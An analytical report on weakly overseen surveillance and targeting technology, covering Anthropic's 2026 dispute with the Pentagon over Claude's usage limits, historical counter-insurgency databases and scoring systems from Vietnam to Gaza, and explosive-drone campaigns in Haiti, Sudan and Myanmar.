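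He obtained records of about 8,200 SWAT deployments from 2010 to 2014, when Maryland required every police agency to record them. The result most relevant to AI is that about 91 per cent of the deployments were to serve search warrants. Fewer than 5 per cent involved a barricaded suspect, the kind of emergency people usually give as the reason for having such a team. Deployments were also more common where more Black people lived. In three large police agencies, a 10 per cent rise in the Black share of an area's population was associated with a rise of about 10.5 per cent in deployments per resident, after he controlled for crime and social conditions. He cautions that a comparison within one state cannot show the cause.

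These studies did not test whether software works, and a rifle's failure to reduce crime is not evidence against a program that finds stolen cars. Mummolo also ran survey experiments in which pictures of heavily armed police made people think crime was worse and weakened their support for the police. Those effects depend on people seeing the equipment, and people seldom see software.

The federal government lost track of many rifles, even though a clerk can count them. Software is harder to count because a force can try it on a free account, share a login with a neighbouring force or receive a new feature in an update. *Surveillance Technologies and Constitutional Law* reports that there is no basic national inventory of the surveillance tools American police use, and that judges rely heavily on what vendors tell them. An official who claims that military software has made a city safer will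 therefore usually have weaker evidence than the Justice Department had in 2017. Better records would help. Gunderson and her colleagues could check the earlier claims only because the Obama rules had required police forces to make regular inventories. Software could in principle provide better records than those inventories, since it can log each search automatically.

### The supplier as a check

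Where no regulator tracks a system, the company that sells it may still know who the customers are and may refuse some uses. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tried to do this with the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War. The main account of what followed is *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

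American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for them were looser than its public ones. By January 2026 the agencies' terms allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove every restriction on the use of its AI model, Claude, and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of its limits but kept those on surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI allows surveillance that existing law did not anticipate, and that Claude was not reliable enough to wage autonomous warfare.

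The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, refused any exception. On 9 January 2026 he ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include "any lawful use" language. At a meeting on 24 February he called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he said, he would either declare it a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act of 1950 to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that the company is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential to it.

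Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. The Pentagon later issued formal designations under two statutes. Anthropic challenged each in a different court (Anthropic, 2026), so there are two rulings.

The California judge ruled for Anthropic on 27 August 2026. She found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism, in breach of the First Amendment, and had given it no fair chance to respond beforehand. The statute in that case concerns the risk that an adversary might sabotage a system, and she found no basis for thinking that Anthropic would. Once the Pentagon has installed a Claude model, the company cannot change it, switch it off or read what users type. She also noted that on 4 March,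 after Hegseth made the formal determination, a senior Pentagon official wrote to Amodei that "we are very close here" on a contract.

A federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had enough grounds to see a security risk in continuing to build Claude into its systems, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that he treated weighing the risks of new technology as part of the defence secretary's job. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November.

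The rulings apply different statutes, and the judges deferred to the Pentagon to different degrees, but neither ruling gives a company a right to keep its limits in a government contract. Even the California judge said that the Pentagon may choose any AI supplier it likes. A supplier's refusal therefore works as a check only while the government wants that supplier's product more than it wants the use the supplier forbids.

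The other suppliers weakened Anthropic's position. Hegseth told the company that the Pentagon had many vendors who had never raised such concerns, and his January order makes the lawful-use clause the standard term for all of them. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break. In a leaked memo, Amodei dismissed the "safety layer" reportedly included in it as "safety theater". He was describing a rival, and a technical control could in principle do more than Anthropic's terms did, because it could block requests that a contract only forbids. Its practical effect depends on what it blocks and who can switch it off.

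### What "lawful use" leaves to the government

A fixed limit prohibits the customer from performing a specific act, even if the law allows it. A lawful-use clause permits any legal use, so what it allows changes with the law and with the government's interpretation of it. In national security matters, the government's own lawyers usually make that interpretation, often in secret.

Suppose the military wants a language model to read intercepted messages, identify boats that may be carrying drugs and direct drones to sink them without further approval. Under peacetime law, killing the crews would be unlawful, and so would using the model this way. But the Justice Department has concluded that the United States is in an armed conflict with the cartels. If that conclusion settles what is lawful, the clause allows the use. Anthropic's limit would still forbid it, because the drones would kill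 without human approval.

A lawful-use clause works much like a self-judging exception. The supplier could sue if the government broke the law, but it would have to prove that the government's classification was wrong, probably without seeing the evidence. With a fixed limit, the supplier would have to prove only what the government did.

Fixed limits also have gaps. Someone must decide when surveillance becomes "mass", and Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude, so it would probably have learned of a breach only from a leak. Its surveillance limit protected only Americans, and its weapons limit did not cover decision support, so an analyst could lawfully and within the terms ask Claude to rank a list of suspects for a human to approve. Anthropic's limits would not have covered many of the uses that fall outside both the AI Act and the talks on autonomous weapons.

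### The case against company limits

Hegseth objected mainly that Anthropic wanted a "veto power" over military operations. Voters can remove a president and Congress can cut off funds, but neither can remove the head of a private company. A company's limits can also be bad. A supplier might forbid the use of its software to defend an ally its owner dislikes, or drop a sensible limit when a rival offers better terms. Unelected people had already used private money to gain considerable influence over public surveillance in Baltimore, though they did so by paying for the cameras, not by limiting their use.

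Soldiers also need to know what their tools will do. A Pentagon official, Emil Michael, said Anthropic's leaders had told him the military would have to call them in real time to ask for an exception to one of the limits. A commander facing incoming missiles could not work that way. The judge found no evidence that the company had sought any other role in operations, but even one call at the wrong moment would be a problem. This objection is strongest against limits that need interpretation during a battle, and has little force against a ban on mass surveillance at home, where officials have time to ask a lawyer or a judge.

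Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer argued in court that a government that dislikes a seller's terms can buy from someone else. This is a good answer to the charge that the company is exercising a veto, because the military can still use other tools. But it is a weaker defence of company limits as a form of oversight, because the forbidden use moves to the next supplier.

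The democratic objection is right that a company should not have the last word on how a state uses force or watches its citizens, but that does not mean the executive should have it alone. A lawful-use clause roughly gives the executive that power when the government's lawyers also decide what is lawful. Congress could write limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance into statute. Elected representatives would then set the limits, which would bind the Pentagon whichever company it bought from.

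## What counter-insurgency records show about data-driven targeting

Officials were ranking people and places by computer decades before AI companies began arguing over contract terms. Armies did so mainly in counter-insurgency, a state's campaign against an armed movement that lives among the population, because the hardest part is identifying the movement's members. Records from Vietnam, Northern Ireland, Xinjiang and the Palestinian territories give some idea of what went into these rankings, who acted on them, and whether outsiders could correct mistakes.

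### Scoring hamlets in Vietnam

In the 1960s the United States fought alongside South Vietnam against the Viet Cong, communist insurgents backed by North Vietnam. American officials set up the Hamlet Evaluation System in 1967 to track who controlled the countryside. At first, military advisers graded each hamlet from A to E based on their own impressions. Two studies in 1968 found that the grades did not always match conditions on the ground, so a consulting firm designed a more objective version.

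Dell and Querubin (2017), in *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention*, reconstructed that version from computer tapes and uncatalogued papers. Advisers answered 169 questions about a hamlet's security, politics and economy, and a mainframe computer sorted most of the answers into 19 groups, called submodels. For each submodel, the computer first treated the five grades as equally likely, then used Bayes's rule to update their probabilities after each answer.

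The formula requires an estimate of how likely each answer is in a very secure hamlet, a somewhat secure one, and so on. The designers collected these estimates by questionnaire from field officers. The officers disagreed widely, so the designers discarded the most extreme figures and averaged the rest. Each submodel produced a number between 1 (very insecure) and 5 (very secure). The computer rounded these to whole numbers and combined them, two or three at a time, into one grade, which was all that planners saw.

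Suppose the system had only two submodels and scored two nearly identical hamlets. Both score 4.2 on the first submodel, which rounds to 4. On the second, one hamlet scores 3.51, which rounds to 4, and the other scores 3.49, which rounds to 3. The computer averages the rounded scores and rounds any half down, so the first hamlet gets a 4 and the second a 3. The second hamlet is rated a whole grade less secure, although the two barely differ. If planners then bomb it more, the reason is mostly luck, so comparing the two hamlets afterwards is a fair test of what the bombing did.

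Dell and Querubin made this comparison for about 12,000 hamlets near a threshold. In the quarter after the computer calculated a score, the share of months with an air or artillery strike near homes was 5.4 percentage points higher in hamlets just below a threshold than in those just above it, against an average of 28 per cent. The hamlets had been similar beforehand, and the threshold made no difference during a 1969 pilot, when the computer calculated scores but nobody sent them to planners. The scores did not affect where ground troops went, so the researchers attribute later differences between the hamlets mainly to air strikes.

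The strikes helped the insurgents. Going from no strikes to the average number raised the chance that a village had a squad of local guerrillas by 27 percentage points, against an average of 38 per cent. It also raised the chance of a Viet Cong attack by 9 points and made the local government 25 points less likely to collect taxes. These estimates are imprecise, and the first could plausibly be anywhere from about 5 to 49 points. But armed forces records and opinion surveys showed a similar pattern, so careless reporting by advisers is unlikely to explain the results.

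The system also created a feedback loop: bombing made a hamlet less secure, the advisers' next answers recorded the decline, and the lower score made further bombing more likely. The score may have described the hamlet quite well, but the military wrongly believed that bombing an insecure hamlet would make it secure. It had the data to test that belief but kept bombing.

The result applies to hamlets that planners bombed with little information, since planners would have bombed a known headquarters regardless of its grade. Bombing was also inaccurate, with half the bombs from one common bomber landing more than 447 feet from the target. A drone that hits one house may cause less anger, but it can still hit the wrong house.

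Kocher, Pepinsky and Kalyvas (2011), in *Aerial Bombing and Counterinsurgency in the Vietnam War*, had reached a similar conclusion with data from the second half of 1969. Among hamlets that the insurgents fully controlled in July, 74 per cent of those bombed in September were still fully under their control in December, compared with 51 per cent of the others. But planners bombed insurgent strongholds about ten times as often as government ones, so the bombed hamlets may have been harder to win back anyway. To account for this, the researchers relied partly on earlier levels of Viet Cong activity, assuming that these affected later control only through bombing. Dell and Querubin think this assumption is unlikely to hold, and their own comparison does not depend on it.

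Bombing civilians does not always backfire. Jason Lyall's 2009 study of Chechnya found that insurgent attacks fell in villages that Russian artillery had shelled more or less at random. Kocher and colleagues suggest that Chechen fighters depended more on their own villages, which could press them to stop, whereas the Viet Cong could get help from elsewhere. They also point out that fewer attacks may mean insurgents already control a place and have no need to fight there.

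The main check from outside the American chain of command was that a South Vietnamese official, usually the province chief, had to approve air strikes. Approval was easy to get, and according to the historian Nick Turse, some officials gave it in advance for a whole region.

### The Phoenix lists

The Phoenix programme dealt with people instead of places, targeting the Viet Cong's civilian organisers, such as party officials, tax collectors and supply workers. The CIA originated it and South Vietnam formally adopted it in 1968. According to a CIA description, district centres kept name indexes, dossiers and files on each area. The centres sent standard forms to Saigon, where clerks transferred the data to punched cards and then to an IBM mainframe.

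*Understanding Civil War Violence through Military Intelligence* (Douglass 2015) analyses the last version of the database, which covers July 1970 to December 1972 and holds up to 45 facts on each of 73,712 suspects. It lists 15,438 as killed, 22,215 as captured, 12,103 as defectors and the rest as still at large. About two-thirds of the entries date from after the person's death, capture or defection. The national computer therefore mostly recorded what the security forces had already done, and they relied more on local blacklists to choose targets.

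One entry concerns To Van Xiem, a party official who defected in March 1971. He had not been on any blacklist, and his name entered the database four days after he defected. His interrogation produced a 30-page report that named 52 other people. A defector could thus give the police dozens of new leads, and he had good reason to please his interrogators.

Phoenix had a rule against acting on one person's word. A suspect living among the population could be arrested only after three reports from different agencies, according to *Everything Senators Might Want to Know About Phoenix* (1973), a CIA briefing for William Colby before his confirmation hearings as the agency's director. Colby had overseen the American side of the programme. In practice, Douglass explains, officials also treated a suspect as confirmed on one "irrefutable" source. The forms for people already killed or captured did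 not record whether anyone had confirmed the suspicion, so the database cannot show how often officers followed the rule. About half of the people captured had not been on any list.

That gap misled later researchers too. Stathis Kalyvas and Matthew Kocher found in 2007 that suspects with strong evidence against them were much less likely to be killed or captured than those with weak evidence, which would have meant the guilty were safer than the innocent. Douglass traced this result to an error archivists made when they converted the data to a modern format. They turned blank entries for confirmation into "No", so all 48,074 people entered after their death, capture or defection counted as unconfirmed.

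Douglass concludes that Phoenix was not mainly an assassination programme, since captures outnumbered killings. This is probably right, but it relies on the programme's own labels. If a militia reported a farmer killed in a raid as a Viet Cong tax collector, the death would count as a success. As early as December 1968, the CIA (1968) could not determine whether the 11,066 people counted so far reflected real losses to the Viet Cong, partly because nobody had tracked what happened to those arrested.

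Colby defended the programme before a House subcommittee in July 1971. Belair (1971), in *U.S. Aide Defends Pacification Program in Vietnam Despite Killings of Civilians*, reported that Colby put the number of dead since 1968 at 20,587 and admitted to occasional assassinations and killings of civilians. Representative Ogden Reid objected that no court would uphold imprisoning civilians without a trial or a lawyer. South Vietnamese provincial committees could detain suspects without trial for up to two years, and then renew the detention.

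Officials described the programme differently depending on the question. In the 1973 briefing, they described it as police work against suspects in towns and villages, and as combat against those in jungle bases, where they said most of the deaths had occurred. In a Senate hearing, a Defense Department official called it an intelligence operation. According to *Phoenix Program Under House Inquiry*, a press report, Senator Edward Kennedy then asked how so many people had died, and the official replied that they had died in military operations. The claim about jungle bases fits poorly with Douglass's data for 1970 to 1972, in which militias that guarded villages and roads accounted for the most captures and killings.

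RAND's *The Phoenix Program and Contemporary Counterinsurgency* (2009) judged that the programme had made a positive contribution but had done substantial political damage. Sharing files between agencies was a sensible response to a secret organisation. But someone outside those agencies needed to check whether the people in the files belonged there, and Congress did not ask until thousands had died.

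### Intelligence files in Northern Ireland

Britain never accepted that it was fighting an armed conflict in Northern Ireland, where republican and loyalist armed groups and the security forces killed about 3,500 people from the late 1960s to 1998. The government called the paramilitaries criminals, and from the mid-1970s the police formally led the campaign with the army in support. The law-enforcement standard therefore governed the use of force, and Britain lost the McCann case under it.

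The army nevertheless collected intelligence on a wartime scale. Soldiers searched about 75,000 homes in 1973 alone and questioned people at checkpoints. In August 1971, using a list based on poor files, troops arrested about 350 people to intern them without trial, and released 104 of them within two days.

Computers made the files easier to search. In *Big Boys' Rules* (1992), the journalist Mark Urban described the army's Vengeful system, which held vehicle records, and its later Crucible system, which held information on people. A soldier who entered a name or number plate got back whatever the army had on it, with no score attached, and an officer decided what to do.

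Britain called the violence crime, but that did not bring these files under civilian oversight. The Data Protection Act of 1984 exempted personal data when national security required it, and a minister's certificate was conclusive proof of that need, so the government judged its own claims to the exemption. In Murray v. the United Kingdom (1994), soldiers had arrested a woman at home on suspicion of collecting money for IRA weapons, recorded her personal details and photographed her without her consent. The European Court of Human Rights found no violation, and accepted that the authorities could keep basic details even of other people present at an arrest.

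The worst known harm came from leaks. In August 1989 loyalists shot dead Loughlin Maginn, a Catholic. To justify the killing, they claimed that he belonged to the IRA, which his family denied, and showed a journalist official intelligence files. A court later convicted two soldiers of the murder. The outcry led to the first of three inquiries by John Stevens, a senior English police officer. In 2003 he reported that the security forces had colluded with loyalist killers, wilfully failed to keep records and withheld evidence.

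Desmond de Silva's review of the murder of the solicitor Patrick Finucane, which the government published in 2012, found 270 leaks from the security forces to the Ulster Defence Association (UDA), the largest loyalist group, between January 1987 and September 1989. In 1985 the domestic intelligence service, MI5, had estimated that 85 per cent of the UDA's targeting intelligence came from the security forces. Brian Nelson, who held the UDA's intelligence files, was also an army agent.

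The rules on policing did have some effect. Soldiers went to prison for murder, and investigators eventually obtained files that a wartime army might have kept secret for much longer. But Stevens and de Silva investigated leaks, agents and killings, and neither measured how many people were in the army's computers by mistake. Someone stopped every week because of a wrong entry had no practical way to find out why.

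### The police platform in Xinjiang

China's campaign in Xinjiang, the north-western region where most of the Uyghur minority lives, began after attacks that killed dozens of people in 2013 and 2014. Chinese leaders called it a people's war on terror but never claimed that an armed conflict existed. They treated it as policing and "de-extremification", under national counter-terrorism law and regional regulations.

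The police system behind the campaign, the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, combines data from cameras, checkpoints, phones and government records with information that officials gather on home visits. For *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019), Human Rights Watch obtained the mobile app that officials used with the platform and examined its code with Cure53, a Berlin security company. The app prompted officials to enter details such as a person's blood type and car colour, and to investigate people the platform had marked as suspicious. Reasons for suspicion included using too much electricity, avoiding the front door, having little contact with neighbours, and using any of 51 network tools, among them WhatsApp.

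Human Rights Watch first reported that the app used face-recognition code from the Chinese company Megvii, but later corrected this because the code was not in operation. The working rules were mostly simple conditions, such as whether the person buying petrol owned the car. Anyone who read them could understand them, so the usual worry that an AI system is too opaque to explain does not apply. Officials detained people even though they knew why the system had flagged them.

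According to a police bulletin that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists released in November 2019, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang in one week of June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them to "education and training", the official name for the camps, and detained 706 under criminal law. In 2020 Human Rights Watch analysed a leaked list of more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu prefecture whom the platform had flagged. About one in ten were held for alleged terrorism or extremism, and most were held for lawful behaviour, such as calling relatives abroad.

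A separate police program checked phones for banned files. Human Rights Watch reported in 2023 that officers in the regional capital, Urumqi, had searched 1.2 million phones nearly 11 million times over nine months. They found about 1,000 different matching files on some 1,400 phones, just over one phone in a thousand. More than half of the matching files that Human Rights Watch could classify were ordinary religious material, and about 4 per cent called for violence.

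These are poor results for a system meant to find terrorists, but most of the detentions were not errors by the government's own standards. Officials treated ordinary religious practice and foreign contacts as signs of danger, so a more accurate program would have flagged more innocent people. Testing the program's error rate, which laws such as the EU's AI Act emphasise, would have caught little of this, and a judge asking what crime each person had committed would have caught much more. Most of the people sent to the camps had no charge, lawyer or trial.

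China says that the centres in Xinjiang provided lawful vocational training and that all trainees had "graduated" by December 2019. The UN human rights office concluded in August 2022 that the detentions may amount to crimes against humanity. The government did not need a war or an exemption from an AI law to carry them out, because China has no independent courts to constrain it.

### Gaza and the West Bank

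The legal status of the Palestinian territories is disputed. Israel regards its campaign in Gaza since the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 as an armed conflict, and says it stopped occupying Gaza in 2005. The International Court of Justice advised in July 2024 that Israel still had an occupier's duties there, in proportion to the control it kept. In November 2024, judges of the International Criminal Court applied the rules for wars between states to the conflict between Israel and Palestine, and the rules for internal conflicts to the fighting between Israel and Hamas. Under all of these views, the law of war governs attacks on fighters in combat.

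The West Bank is different because Israeli forces there mostly do policing under military rule, which is subject to the law-enforcement standard. Israel denies that human rights treaties bind it in the territory, and the International Court of Justice has rejected that position. In 2006, Israel's Supreme Court held that the army may not kill a civilian who takes part in hostilities if it can arrest him instead, and that an independent investigation must follow each targeted killing.

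Most of what is public about Israel's targeting software for Gaza comes from officers who spoke anonymously. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published the accounts of six of them in +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner, Local Call. They described Lavender, a system that learned from data about known militants and scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. Being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant or changing phones often could raise a person's score. The officers said Lavender marked up to 37,000 people as suspected militants in the first weeks of the war. A second system, the Gospel, recommended buildings to target.

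According to these officers, the army had checked a sample and found that Lavender was right about 90 per cent of the time. They then spent about 20 seconds on each name, mostly to confirm that the target was a man. If the figures are right, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were wrongly marked, and checking their sex would not have caught the errors that involved men. Two of the officers also said that, early in the war, the army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. Another program alerted officers when a marked man came home, so his family was often in the house.

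The number of targets depended on where officers set the threshold. A lower threshold added thousands of names without any new evidence about those people, much as rounding moved a Vietnamese hamlet from one grade to another. Setting the threshold is therefore a decision about whom to kill, and the officers did not describe any outside review of it.

The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists or to predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts examine each target independently under the law of war. The denial is hard to reconcile with a public talk in 2023, in which a senior officer of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described using machine learning to find members of armed groups. The officer also stressed that people made the decisions. There is therefore good evidence that such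 software exists, but the figures of 37,000 names, 90 per cent accuracy and 20 seconds of review per target come only from the officers' accounts.

Later reporting supports parts of the account. The New York Times found in December 2024 that an order issued on the first day of the war let officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in a strike, including strikes on ordinary fighters. In August 2025 the Guardian, +972 and Local Call reported on an Israeli intelligence database that listed about 8,900 named fighters as dead or probably dead in May 2025. Gaza's health ministry had counted about 53,000 dead by then, so named fighters made up roughly one in six. The military disputed the figures. The remaining five-sixths were not necessarily all civilians, because some dead fighters may never have been on the list. The data also do not show how many people died because of software.

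Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) reports that four Israeli digital tools relied on faulty data and inexact approximations in Gaza. It also makes a legal argument, directly relevant to the 20 seconds, that a party using AI to speed up its attacks cannot use lack of time to excuse skipping precautions. This is a sound reading of the duty to take feasible precautions, because the army chose the pace of its attacks.

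Israeli forces also use software to identify Palestinians who are not targets. The Washington Post reported in 2021 that soldiers in the West Bank photographed residents for a phone app called Blue Wolf, and that units competed for prizes for taking the most pictures. After each photo, the app showed a colour indicating whether to detain the person, arrest them or let them pass. Amnesty International found in 2023 that a system called Red Wolf scanned faces at checkpoints in Hebron and added people it did not recognise to the database without their consent. The military described its work there as routine security operations.

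The mistaken detention of the poet Mosab Abu Toha in Gaza became public because he was well known. In November 2023 Israeli soldiers pulled him out of a crowd leaving northern Gaza, and The New York Times later reported that face-recognition software had linked him to a wanted list. The army released him after two days, and he said soldiers had told him his detention was a mistake. If the army had killed him in a drone strike on the same evidence, it could not have corrected the mistake.

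In September 2025, Microsoft cut off some services to an Israeli military unit after the Guardian reported that Unit 8200 was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on the company's servers. Microsoft's terms prohibited mass surveillance of civilians anywhere, so it did not need to decide whether Gaza was occupied. But the company acted on a newspaper report, and the unit could look for another provider.

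### What the surviving records leave out

Officials would probably have destroyed the American tapes that Dell and Querubin used if lawyers had not subpoenaed them in a lawsuit involving IBM. Some months are missing, and the hamlet data leave out places under full Viet Cong control because advisers could not collect answers there. The Northern Irish files became partly public because inquiries had legal powers to demand them, while most of what is known about Xinjiang and Gaza comes from leaks.

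Officers talk to journalists when something troubles them, so a system that worked carefully would get less coverage. Failures in the most secretive programmes may also go unreported because no one is willing to talk. The cases therefore show how these systems can fail, but not how often they do or whether lightly supervised systems are worse on average than well-supervised ones.

Most of the systems were also not AI in today's sense. The hamlet score was a fixed formula built on officers' guesses, Phoenix and the Northern Irish computers stored and retrieved files, and the app in Xinjiang mostly applied rules that officials had written. Only Lavender reportedly learned from examples which patterns to look for. Current models can process far more material and may make fewer mistakes, so their error rates can't be predicted from the older figures. The older cases are a better guide to how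 officials use a list once they have it.

Better evidence is possible because modern systems can log every score and strike. If Israel released Lavender's scores, researchers could compare people just above and below the cut-off, as Dell and Querubin compared hamlets. They could learn how many people died because of a small difference in a score, though they would still need other evidence to establish who was a fighter.

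## Where lightly overseen AI is used against people today

The counter-insurgency files describe particular programmes. Even a long list of alarming cases cannot show whether the least-overseen uses of AI are concentrated in exempt settings, because that depends on all current uses. The claim that they are would be stronger if the same technology faced real checks when police used it and hardly any under an exemption, especially if officials had chosen the exempt label to avoid those checks. It would be weaker if the most autonomous weapons were used where nobody disputes which law applies, or if oversight were just as poor where the rules formally bind.

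People often confuse remotely piloted, AI-assisted and autonomous weapons in public debate. A person steers a remotely piloted drone by video until it explodes. An AI-assisted system uses software to help a person find or hit a target. Only a weapon that selects its own targets is autonomous. Most of the killing described below involves remotely piloted drones, and those cases reveal little about AI.

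### Explosive drones in Haiti

Since 1 March 2025, a task force set up by Haiti's prime minister, Alix Didier Fils-Aimé, has attacked gangs with small drones that carry explosives. Il Post's *Come funziona la campagna con i droni esplosivi contro le gang* (2026), reported from Port-au-Prince, says almost 200 foreign contractors are involved. They belong to Vectus Global, a company run by Blackwater founder Erik Prince, and work with some Haitian police officers. Troops from El Salvador, who arrived at the end of October 2026, now fly explosive drones as well. The Gang Suppression Force, a separate force authorised by the UN Security Council, says it uses drones only for reconnaissance.

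Human Rights Watch (2026) analysed attacks that organisations working in Haiti had reported up to 21 January 2026. Small Wars Journal's *Third Generation Gangs Strategic Note No. 61* (2026) quotes its finding that 141 operations killed at least 1,243 people, of whom 43 adults and 17 children reportedly did not belong to criminal groups. These 60 people were just under 5 per cent of the dead. The UN human rights office also counted 60 dead bystanders for almost the same period, but its count included deaths from helicopter fire and had 13 children rather than 17. The two counts may well rely on the same local sources, which would make their agreement weaker confirmation.

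The *Quarterly Report on the Human Rights Situation in Haiti* (2026), from the UN's office there (BINUH), allows a comparison of drone and helicopter attacks with ordinary police raids. In the last three months of 2025, ground operations killed or injured 789 people, of whom 147 (19 per cent) were bystanders. Drones and helicopters killed or injured between 520 and 590 people, depending on whether the overall total includes summary executions by police. Of those, 32 (about 6 per cent) were bystanders.

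On these numbers, the drones look more discriminating than the police on the ground. But the comparison depends on who counts as a gang member, and BINUH has so few field staff that it often cannot determine the ages of young people killed in these operations. Establishing whether someone killed had fought for a gang or only sold it phone cards is unlikely to be easier.

Death counts for a single strike can differ widely. On 20 September 2025, drones hit a party in Simon Pelé, a gang-held neighbourhood, while children were playing in the street nearby. According to figures collected by Small Wars Journal, the UN human rights office counted four dead children, Médecins Sans Frontières three, and the Associated Press at least eight.

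BINUH's later quarterly figures come from Small Wars Journal, BINUH's *Haiti* (2026) and Global Issues' *Haiti* (2026).

| Period | Share of all people killed or injured who were hit in security operations | Bystanders killed or injured by drones |
|---|---|---|
| October–December 2025 | 62 per cent | 32, including by helicopters |
| January–March 2026 | More than 69 per cent | 69 |
| April–June 2026 | More than 40 per cent | 9 |
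| July–September 2026 | More than half | At least 14 |

Greater care may partly explain the fall after March, but Il Post reports that the gangs have also abandoned some of the central neighbourhoods that the drones hit most often. The campaign has had some success. A cleric who has lived in Haiti for many years told the paper that drones had helped the police take a mountain checkpoint near Kenscoff, an area where gangs killed 164 civilians in July and August. The Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime, a research group, found in March 2026 that the strikes had forced gang leaders to keep moving, but no major leader had been killed or arrested. Some leaders had started to surround themselves with civilians.

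All the drones in these accounts are remotely piloted. The pilot wears a closed headset and sees through the drone's camera until it explodes. Reuters' *1200 people dead as Haitian security forces ramp up targeting of gangs* (2026) also describes controllers who track suspects by live video. No public evidence suggests that software chooses the targets, but very little is public about how anyone chooses them. A former UN planner quoted in Inter-American Dialogue's *What’s Behind the Use of Drones in Haiti’s Conflict?* noted that almost nothing has been made public about the Vectus contract or its targeting criteria.

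### Which rules apply in Haiti

Lawyers disagree about whether Haiti is in an armed conflict. Five academics who took part in War Watch, a Geneva Academy project that classifies conflicts, argue in the Lieber Institute's *Haiti’s Gang Violence and the Armed Conflict Threshold* (2026) that Haiti is in one with Viv Ansanm, a coalition of gangs. The coalition controls 85 to 90 per cent of the capital and has an estimated 12,000 to 20,000 members. It has sub-commanders, pools its money, and carried out coordinated attacks on state institutions on 29 February 2024. War Watch found that it meets even the stricter test of Additional Protocol II, which Haiti has joined.

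The UN human rights office and Human Rights Watch apply police rules instead, and the Security Council mentioned only human rights law when it created the Gang Suppression Force. Whether most of the strikes were lawful depends on which rules apply. In an armed conflict, the task force may kill Viv Ansanm's fighters without trying to arrest them. Under police rules, the strikes would probably be extrajudicial killings, according to a Lieber Institute analysis. Up to half of Viv Ansanm's members may be children, and the law of war lets an attacker target even a child who is taking a direct part in the fighting.

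The intensity of the violence is hard to deny, but it is less clear than the authors allow that Viv Ansanm is organised. Fighting between rival gangs killed 463 people in two parts of the capital between April and June 2026, according to BINUH. If coalition members fought on both sides, as seems likely given how much of the city the coalition holds, its leaders do not control it very well. The drone campaign also hits gangs across the region, and a conflict with Viv Ansanm would not make members of an unaffiliated gang lawful targets.

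Either reading requires some kind of investigation, at least where there are signs of a crime. By the end of 2025, BINUH had heard of no investigation into any death or injury that the security forces or the company had caused, including deaths and injuries of children. The task force works outside the normal oversight of the police, according to IntelliNews' *Haiti security forces killed over 1,200 people with drones in ten months* (2026). Amnesty International's *Haiti* asks the government to say who operates the drones and under what legal framework, which suggests that the government has explained little about either.

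Haiti is therefore an awkward example for critics of carve-outs, because the lack of oversight there does not come from a clause in an AI law. The UN thinks the stricter body of law applies, but no one enforces it. The most practical check may be the US State Department, which licensed Vectus to export its services and could attach conditions to that licence or withdraw it. Common Dreams reported that Joaquin Castro, a Democratic member of Congress, questioned officials about a Pentagon plan to formalise coordination between the company, the task force and the Gang Suppression Force. Closer coordination would give American officials more influence over the strikes and more responsibility for them.

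### Drones in internal wars

Sudan's army has been at war with the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group, since April 2023. In a statement reproduced in allAfrica's *Sudan* (2026), the UN human rights office confirmed that the war killed more than 2,230 civilians between January and October 2026, over 1,630 of them in drone strikes. The office documented at least 39 drone strikes on markets and 16 on health facilities in the first half of the year. Between 20 October and 4 November, 29 strikes that it attributes to the RSF hit electricity facilities and fuel stations in 11 states.

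The UN figures are not broken down by type of drone. Large armed drones have pilots on the ground. Long-range one-way drones usually fly to coordinates that a person enters before launch, and nobody steers them at the end. Having no crew does not make either kind an autonomous weapon. When a drone hits a market, the most likely explanations are that a person chose to hit the market, chose the target badly, or did not care who was there.

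Myanmar's army has moved towards simpler technology in some of its attacks. UN investigators found that it increasingly uses motorised paragliders and gyrocopters (small, cheap aircraft with a free-spinning rotor) in air attacks that kill civilians, according to the Associated Press' *Investigators say Myanmar's military has escalated airstrikes against civilians* (2026). The UN attributed at least 702 verified civilian deaths to the military between August 2025 and January 2026 and called air strikes the largest cause of destruction and suffering, according to The Straits Times' *Myanmar army killed over 700 civilians in six months* (2026). The army also uses piloted explosive drones. Burma News International's *Myanmar Junta Drone Attack Kills Displaced Elderly Woman in Rakhine State* describes one hitting a village at about 2 a.m. and killing a 63-year-old woman who had already fled fighting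 elsewhere.

In June 2026 the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, warned that autonomous weapons must not become a "licence for atrocity crimes" (BSS, *Robot weapons must not become 'licence for atrocity crimes'*, 2026). In the same speech he cited deaths from drone attacks in Sudan, Myanmar and elsewhere. His fear about where the technology is heading is reasonable, but citing these deaths does not show that autonomous weapons caused them. A treaty on autonomous weapons would not cover most of these strikes, and the law of war already forbids attacks on markets and hospitals.

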